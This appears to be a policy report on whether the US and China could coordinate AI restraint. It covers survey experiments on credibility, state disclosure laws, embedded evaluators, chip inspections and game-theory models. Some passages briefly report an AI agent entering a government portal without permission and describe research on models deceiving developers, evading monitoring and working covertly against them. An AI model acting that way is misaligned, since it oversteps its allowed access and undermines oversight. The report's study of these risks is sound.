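Mentioning China changes some people's minds. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, about 19% of respondents initially preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% did, though half still preferred limits.

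A poll's wording can affect its results as much as the rival it names. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans supported a "careful controlled approach" to AI, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. The alternative was to move quickly to build the most powerful systems. TIME gives the margin of error as 3.4%, but this covers only chance differences in who was sampled. The wording could have shifted the result by much more, because few people like to say they are against being careful.

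Opinion also looks firmer when a survey leaves out a compromise option. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that 69% of Australians favoured strict rules over minimal ones when the survey did not offer a balanced approach. Some of them would presumably have chosen one.

When actually deciding whether to slow down, Americans would not know what China was going to do. The Change Research question comes fairly close to this situation because it presents losing the lead as a possibility. A better test would randomly assign respondents to three groups and tell the first that China would also slow down, the second that it would not, and the third that nobody knew. If the third group answered much like the second, they would be treating uncertainty as a refusal. Their support for restraint would then depend heavily on whether anyone could find out what China was doing.

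### Whether people believe promises of restraint

Experiments can help explain why people hold the beliefs that polls record. When researchers randomly vary one detail of a story, they can attribute any difference in the answers to that detail. Patell and Guest rely on two such experiments in discussing whether a rival would believe an American promise not to threaten its survival.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a March 2018 experiment that asked 1,028 Americans to imagine they were policy advisers during a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. The researchers varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether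 China had kept an earlier agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then estimated how likely China was to challenge American forces even if it got the islands. Cebul and colleagues report in their supplement that, on a five-point scale, respondents found China's assurance about 0.34 points more credible if China had kept the agreement with Vietnam, and about 0.18 points less credible if it had military superiority. The effect of the good record is only about a twelfth of the length of the scale, but that record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

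The experiment supports Patell and Guest's view that power makes a promise harder to believe and that a record of restraint helps. In this story, the record more than made up for the military superiority. But that superiority was limited to one region. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would be a far larger change, and no state has a record of restraint with that much power.

In the other experiment, conducted in May 2024, Makito Takei showed 1,515 American adults a story set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Some respondents also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. For China, the extra information lowered belief in its future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale and reduced the share of respondents likely to believe them by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drops were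 only 0.16 points and 5 percentage points, and the 5-point drop could have been due to chance.

Takei found that people abroad see a state as somewhat less credible after it breaks a promise, though the effect was less consistent when he asked about trust in the country or willingness to work with its government. He concludes, with caveats, that this damage to a country's reputation can make its assurances credible, and Patell and Guest cite him for this. But his respondents were judging a country that had already broken its word, so the result doesn't show that the risk of such damage had led anyone to believe the promise more, which Takei leaves as an open question.

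Voters might also punish a leader who breaks a promise of peace, but the evidence is mixed. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Takei and Paolino could not reproduce the result in 2023.

A rival would also have to know that the leader's voters would object. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 1,404 Americans and found that people in a threatened country do recognise that the other side's leader would suffer politically at home for backing down. The experiment was about threats, though, and voters who condemn a leader for backing down might forgive one who breaks a promise not to fight.

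Reassuring words may have some effect even without such penalties. In another experiment, staff at American foreign policy think tanks and members of the public read about a rising power's foreign aid and investment. Actions that supported the existing international order generally reassured them more than statements did. But when the country followed prevailing norms, there was evidence that adding friendly statements could make them feel substantially less threatened than its conduct alone did.

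### What costs add to a threat

Quek tested his four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults recruited through an online marketplace in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of signal at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

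| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high reducible cost raised the rating by 1.84 points, more than twice as much as a high cost of any other kind. For installment costs, the difference between a threat with no cost and one with a high cost was small enough to be due to chance. Quek suggests that low costs of the other three kinds may not have helped because a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. If reassurance works the same way, a small gesture of restraint might achieve nothing.

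The average ratings in the column for free threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the story described the absence of a cost, even though the threat cost X nothing in every version. That gap is larger than the increase a high cost produced for any signal except reducible costs. Reducible costs also had the lowest rating in the free version and almost the same rating as tying hands in the high-cost version, so part of their apparent advantage may come from the wording of the free version.

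The result looks encouraging for Patell and Guest's proposal, because an escrow for AI chips would be a reducible cost. But Quek's respondents were judging a threat, and an aggressive state has more reason to fake a promise of peace. The United States would also have to keep the peace to get its chips back, whereas Country X recovered its whole cost by going to war.

### From survey respondents to governments

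These experiments were about islands, military build-ups, foreign aid and an unnamed territory, and none varied what people knew about a rival's AI plans. America's New Majority Project came closest when it repeated its question after raising the threat from China. But it asked the same people twice and reported no comparison group, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed the pollster's purpose. A more direct test could show officials the same photographs of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia and vary only whether an attached memo described the work there as commercial or military.

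Most of the participants were ordinary Americans, not intelligence analysts or heads of government. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction, though perhaps more or less strongly, and found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Quek cites an experiment in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. But leaders and intelligence agencies also have secret reports and personal impressions to consider, and Yarhi-Milo found that the two groups often focus on different evidence from each other.

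Officials also have to decide what happened before they can react to it. Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam could take this as fact, but in a real dispute the Chinese and American governments might disagree about whether anyone had broken the agreement. People could argue in similar ways about an AI company's pause or a government's offer of inspections.

These experiments also can't show whether it was wise to believe an assurance. The China in the story had no plans beyond what the researchers wrote, so no guess about its intentions could be right or wrong. If researchers found wording for a promise that convinced nearly everyone, an aggressive government could use the same words.

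## Transparency measures and what each can reveal

Anyone can make a promise, so outsiders need ways to check what developers and states are doing. Three American states have passed disclosure laws, two leading companies have agreed to admit outside evaluators, and researchers have worked out how rival governments might inspect each other's data centres. Depending on the measure, outsiders can learn about a company's stated plans, its internal conduct or its physical resources.

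Who receives the information also matters. A confidential summary sent to a state office in California may help officials there, but it does not inform voters in Ohio or the government in Beijing. The table lists the main measures and the questions about intentions (aim, use and willingness to stop) that each could help answer.

| Measure | What it exposes | Who sees it | Who checks it | Questions it helps with |
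|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Stated plans | Everyone | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Willingness to stop, if the company names conditions |
| Risk summaries for internal models | Conduct, in outline | State officials | No outside check except in Illinois from 2028 | Use inside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Conduct | The evaluators, and the public in part | The evaluators | Willingness to stop; perhaps aim |
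| Auditors under the White House Accord | Conduct | The company's board | Auditors the company hires | Little about any of them |
| Whistleblowing | Conduct and private plans | Managers and officials | Officials and courts | Possibly all three |
| Inspections and records of chip use | Physical resources | The other state's inspectors | The same inspectors | Willingness to stop, once there is an agreement |

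### Laws that make companies publish their plans

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased models from theft. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

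New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has similar requirements. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its own law in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify the yearly independent audit as that law's main addition (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

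| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in this act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

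None of the three laws requires a company to say whether it is trying to build superintelligence. A company must list the "intended uses" of each model it releases, but "writing, coding and research" would probably satisfy that requirement. The laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company therefore doesn't have to consider in its framework what the armed forces might lawfully do with its model, the use that most worries rival governments.

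The frameworks are more useful for judging whether a company would stop. A company can commit itself by writing in its framework that it will halt training at a certain threshold, because the states can fine it for breaking the framework. But the laws do not require such a promise, and the maximum Californian fine is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Within eight weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It did not cite the law as a reason, so the timing may be a coincidence. The duty to publish and justify changes at least makes it harder for companies to withdraw promises quietly.

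SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a company's claims on that subject slightly more credible. During the bill's passage, amendments exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Advocacy groups disagree with some politicians about whether this is enough. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments, but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Compulsory publication also removes one source of evidence about companies' intentions. When frameworks were voluntary, outsiders could learn something from a company's refusal to publish one, but once every company has to publish, they can learn only from what the frameworks contain.

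Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors will check whether a company kept to its framework and followed the law, so a company with an undemanding framework could still get an excellent report. The act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, though the company may make them read it on site and forbid them to take notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

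The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest rules generally cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Much of what the Commission receives is confidential, so its officials may know far more about these companies than the public does.

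### How much companies disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI companies publish. The researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged about 40 points out of 100, compared with 58 for those in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

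The 18-point drop overstates how much more secretive the industry became, because the index had also changed some of its indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But the index found that companies disclosed particularly little about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models on society.

A high score is also weak evidence of good intentions. IBM sells AI to businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable models, so it may have less to lose by explaining how it trains its own. The index is better evidence of whether researchers can study a model than of what the company would do with a superintelligent one.

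### Models that never leave the company

Disclosure laws are weakest for models that companies have not released, which are the ones a rival government would most want to know about. SB 53 requires a company to publish a risk report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use does not count, nor does giving a third party access mainly for evaluation. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it has no duty to publish a report on it.

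California does require large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. New York's law is slightly stricter because the state must agree to any different schedule. All three states exempt these summaries from their public records laws. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made the assessments public, according to the State Assembly's analysis.

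The summaries could still be useful to officials. A company that had assigned a powerful model to design its own successor might have to describe the risks months before the public heard of the model. But the laws require companies to summarize whatever assessments they have made, and most of the detail depends on each company's own framework. New York's officials can share these summaries with other government bodies. California's sharing provision mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, so it is less clear that federal officials would see the summaries California receives.

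The European rules have a similar limit, because they apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. A developer that plans to sell a model there can have duties before its release, but most of these duties probably wouldn't apply to a model that the developer only ever used for its own research.

### How long an incident can stay unknown

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI disclosed this in September, at least two months later. The dates alone do not show whether the company noticed late or waited to tell people. Either way, Australians did not know over the winter that an American company's software had accessed a government system.

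A 15-day reporting deadline might not have helped. SB 53 sets that deadline for "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could enter a government portal without causing an incident that meets any of these conditions. According to the State Assembly, amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified either.

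Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little about it. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries from January 2027 that group incidents together and leave out names. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Australia would have to rely on American officials to pass on a warning. Governments could arrange to warn each other directly, as the United States and China have begun to do through their incident channel, but only if companies had told them first.

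Faster reporting would mainly help people limit the damage. It would reveal less about intentions, because OpenAI presumably did not want its agent to enter the portal. But how a company handles an embarrassing incident is some evidence of how it would handle a more serious one, and a long delay makes its promises of openness less credible.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can see things that a company would not put in a public report. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers access close to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and the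 architecture (internal design) of its models.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators on a middle tier get less information but can also publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation on the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

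This arrangement could help outsiders interpret what happens in January. If Anthropic began training its next model with important security work unfinished, METR's researchers would be in a good position to notice and report it. They are less likely to learn what Amodei would do if a competitor pulled far ahead, because they have access comparable to that of risk assessors, not directors. An honest report that Anthropic's safeguards are effective would also not show what the company plans to do with a model it considers safe.

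OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot programme will lead to fuller access.

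Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can make models do so, whether any model has tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Even if they find that the models faithfully do what OpenAI wants, that would not be evidence that OpenAI's aims are good.

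Apollo's terms are also most restrictive for the evidence that would reveal most about intentions, which is what employees say in conversations with Apollo. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that managers had decided to ignore a safety threshold if a competitor passed it first. Apollo might find no document to prove this. However, it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so a refusal would still give outsiders some information.

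Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they examine. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay them. Anthropic's criteria include financial independence, but it will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

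An evaluator that depends on a company for money or access might soften its criticism without saying anything false. Illinois tries to prevent this in its audits by barring the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring fees that depend on the result. But the company still chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wanted to be rehired would have some reason to soften its criticism.

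### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord extends outside checks to companies that had not invited them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

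By early December the companies had mostly agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators are an early step, and Anthropic was already working with METR.

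The audits may be hard to compare. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the controls. Google's auditor might spend months trying to defeat the company's monitoring, while Meta's might only check that the right policies exist. Both companies could announce that they had passed. The auditors report to the board committees, so outsiders may see only what the companies choose to publish.

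Even a thorough audit would mostly test whether a company's controls work. A company set on building superintelligence as fast as possible would also want working controls, because its business would suffer if its agents attacked other companies. The accord asks companies to fix the faults they find. Audits would reveal more about a company's willingness to stop if the accord also named a fault serious enough to halt training.

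In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This may give the federal government information that the public lacks, but a company with something to hide could decline to take part.

### Employees who report concerns

Employees may hear about plans that a company would not disclose to an auditor. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report violations of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed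 to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill. SB 53 also does not cover public posts, which Coxon used to make his accusations.

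Outside evaluators aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients either. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but if employees think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less, even when working on site.

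Whistleblower laws work best when the conduct being reported breaks a rule. An engineer who learns that her company has lied about its framework can report a violation. If she learns that the chief executive would never stop, whatever competitors did, she may have the best available evidence of the company's intentions but nothing illegal to report. She might still persuade officials that the plan is a specific danger, though that would be harder before the time to stop had come.

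### Inspecting chips and data centres

Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's auditors or company reports, so they would need to check physical facts for themselves. The closest precedents are the START treaties on American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons. Under New START, which was in force from 2011 until February 2026, each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base. Inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

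The two countries carried out 328 such inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The inspections gave each side good evidence of the other's forces, but little of its broader plans. They were still going on when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the Americans could not have predicted the annexation by counting warheads.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. Alternatively, inspectors could check approximate locations remotely by having the chips respond to servers at known places. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but the chips would need better protection against tampering than they have now.

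Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which could show what chips are computing as well as where they are. A data centre keeps records of its work, and inspectors verify enough of them to rule out a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 90% of that time, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, too few for a training run that needs 5 million. But inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across months and sites, because the total could eventually be enough for such a run.

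Confirming the other 90% is harder. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in another data centre and compare the results, but this would require a data centre that both countries trust not to leak their secrets, and none exists yet.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. They might let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the site. The owner could still use the chips to answer users' questions but could not efficiently use them for a large training run. Like a foreclosure guarantee, this would reassure a rival without revealing anything about the owner's intentions. Scher and Thiergart think it probably needs only small changes to existing technology.

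### Six ways to check the same agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, combines several of these methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to eventually be able to verify an agreement by itself, so that the system still works if one fails. The paper covers rules on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, and draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

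| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Basic versions exist; serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and trusted data centres |
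| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state collects its own evidence | Already in use for other agreements; effectiveness unclear |

The layers that governments could use soonest all rely on people, so their success depends partly on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their government. Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but a Chinese researcher would probably still risk more by reporting a violation than an American one would.

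The layers that rely on hardware would depend less on anyone's courage, but states could probably get around them until researchers solve several problems. Baker and colleagues recommend funding, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment before governments rely on it. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, which is encouraging, but it will take more work to turn those answers into a device that American and Chinese generals would both trust.

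Even perfect verification would only show whether a state was following the agreed rule. If the rule limited the size of training runs, inspectors could confirm that China had stayed below the limit without learning whether it hoped to build superintelligence later. The limit also would not guarantee that China's models were safe, because training methods keep improving. But states that want to slow down together may not need to know each other's long-term aims if each can see that the other has so far slowed down.

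A government's willingness to accept inspections is some evidence of its intentions. But the repeated visits and disruption are an installment cost, and an aggressive government might also accept it, as in Patell and Guest's model.

### What disclosure costs

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models even from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A competitor that learned how Anthropic trains its models could save years of research. If careful companies had to disclose more than careless ones, the disclosures could also help the careless companies catch up.

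Disclosure can also help attackers. A detailed assessment of how a model might escape monitoring lists the weaknesses in that monitoring. California's legislature gave this as a reason for exempting internal risk assessments and incident reports from its public records law. When states inspect each other, an inspector in a data centre could be a spy, and a device that records the traffic between chips might also record the model.

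One way to protect sensitive information is to give it to fewer people. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators from METR to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic designed METR's access itself, whereas a bank can't decide how much access its regulator has. METR also keeps its embedded team separate, so colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team learns.

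Limiting who can see sensitive information protects secrets, but everyone else then has to trust the people who saw it. An American who respects METR may find its report on Anthropic convincing, but officials in Beijing probably will not. A confidential summary held in a Californian office would reassure them even less, since they would not know what it contained.

Companies can also disclose information for show. A long safety report may leave out the decision that matters most, and a company can invite evaluators to study a problem it has already solved. Outsiders should check who chose the subject of an evaluation and whether the evaluators could publish bad news. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is stronger on publication. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo will list the questions it could not assess.

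The most ambitious way to address fears about secrecy is a tool that confirms one fact and reveals nothing else, as the covers on New START's warheads did. Some AI chips already have a protected area that can be set to run only code that both sides have approved. A Chinese laboratory might load its model there, and an American inspector might supply a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Both could then see the score without seeing each other's files. They would also need proof that the tested model was the one the laboratory used every day.

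Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state and that the tests are immature. A secure chip could correctly report that a model had passed a test that was too easy. Until the tools improve, governments could make up for some of the tools' weaknesses by allowing more in-person inspection, though this would also expose more to the other side's spies.

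## Whether coordinated restraint is possible when intentions are uncertain

Even if inspectors could confirm what every large data centre in China was doing, Washington would still have to guess what Beijing planned to do in five years. This can look like proof that the two countries will never slow AI down together. The argument goes like this:

- An actor will hold back only if it is confident that its rivals will hold back too.
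- It can be confident of that only if it knows its rivals' intentions.
- Nobody can know those intentions well enough.
- Coordinated restraint therefore fails.

The claim that nobody can know intentions well enough to coordinate restraint has the most evidence. The Chinese government's documents are ambiguous, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's founders could not agree among themselves. But how much an actor needs to know depends on what it would lose by trusting the wrong rival, and in a simple game-theory model the knowledge needed can vary widely.

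### How much confidence restraint requires

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best, because a race is dangerous for everyone. If the chance that China restrains itself is *p*, the United States can expect 4*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from racing (3 if China restrains itself and 2 if it doesn't). Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least two-thirds. The American government doesn't need to be certain that China will restrain itself, but a 50% chance isn't enough.

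Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, because the winner could dominate the loser. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the value of *p*. An American government that was certain Xi would show restraint would still race, since 5 is more than 4. Better knowledge of his intentions would not help, because the US would now have reason to race even if it trusted him.

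These results change if countries can detect cheating. Suppose each country has an 80% chance of noticing that the other is cheating in time to start racing too, in which case both get 2. A country that shows restraint while its rival cheats can then expect 1.6 instead of 0. A country that cheats on a restrained rival can expect 2.2 if racing alone is worth 3, or 2.6 if it is worth 5. The table shows how likely the rival must be to show restraint for restraint to be the better choice.

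| Chance of catching cheating in time | If racing alone pays 3 | If racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No level is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

If racing can't be detected, the American government has to know what kind of rival it faces. A China that values racing alone at 3 would restrain alongside a partner it trusted, while a China that values it at 5 would race regardless. If racing had an 80% chance of being detected, either would restrain if it saw at least a 22% chance of American restraint. Washington would then not need to know which of the two it faced, so checks on conduct can replace much of the knowledge of intentions that coordinated restraint would otherwise require.

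Detection can't fully replace knowledge of a rival's intentions. A rival that valued racing alone at more than 12 would cheat despite an 80% chance of detection, and one that valued it at 100 would cheat unless the chance was about 98%. Outsiders therefore still need a rough idea of how tempting domination is, and the temptation may grow as AI shifts power towards the leader. Even with good detection, if two countries are each sure the other will race, both are right to race. But with an 80% chance of detection, a country that restrains while the other races expects to end up only 0.4 worse off than if it had raced too, compared with 2 without detection, so going first is less risky.

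A pact can also make restraint more rewarding. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal is self-enforcing, so neither side has to trust the other's motives. If such sharing raised the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 6, restraint would be worthwhile for a country two-thirds confident that its rival would also hold back, even if racing alone were worth 5 and nobody could detect cheating.

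### Catching cheating in time

*AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, borrows the concept of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. It is how long a country that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. Negotiators can choose limits that make breakout time longer than the other side needs to notice and react.

The statistician William Fithian told the science magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A rival that discovered such a run after two months would have at least two more months to respond before it finished. A hidden site with 10,000 similar chips would need at least 40 to 60 months to do the same work, if training methods stayed the same.

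The rival must also be able and willing to respond. A country that had dismantled its data centres, or whose researchers had found other jobs, might catch the cheating and still lose. An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If both governments acted on only half of the cheating they caught, an 80% chance of detection would have the same effect as a 40% chance. When the payoff from racing alone is 5, the confidence needed would rise from 22% to 86%.

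NIPP is writing about arms control in general, and an AI agreement might be easier to enforce because the response to cheating could be to let American companies resume work they wanted to do anyway. That takes less political courage than sanctions or an air strike. But companies that want to resume training also have a reason to exaggerate weak evidence of cheating.

Good detection doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018. According to the LessWrong post, it left because of political pressures that had little to do with breakout time. An AI agreement could fail the same way after an election, even if both sides had kept to it.

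### When knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous

More information about rivals is not always good for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0 if they don't mind who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

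With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Teams that don't know how capable they or their rivals are have little reason to take risks with safety. A team that knows only that it is weak has to skimp on safety to have a chance, although it wins only if the other team is weaker still. When both teams know how capable each one is, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.3, because any more caution would tempt the other team to overtake it.

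When teams are less hostile and capability matters less, knowing only one's own capability can become more dangerous than knowing everything. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, disaster occurs 78% of the time when teams know only their own capability and 67% of the time when they know everything. Ignorance is still the safest, with disaster 50% of the time.

The model is a better argument against announcing that a race is close than against letting inspectors check a limit both sides have accepted, and it does not show that governments should remain ignorant about each other. It concerns information about capabilities, and its teams already know how hostile they all are, which is close to knowing each other's intentions. The teams also have no way to agree to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust such an agreement would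 need.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their two-state model adds "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a lead turns into a victory. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins about 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, but more than 99% of the time if it is 10.

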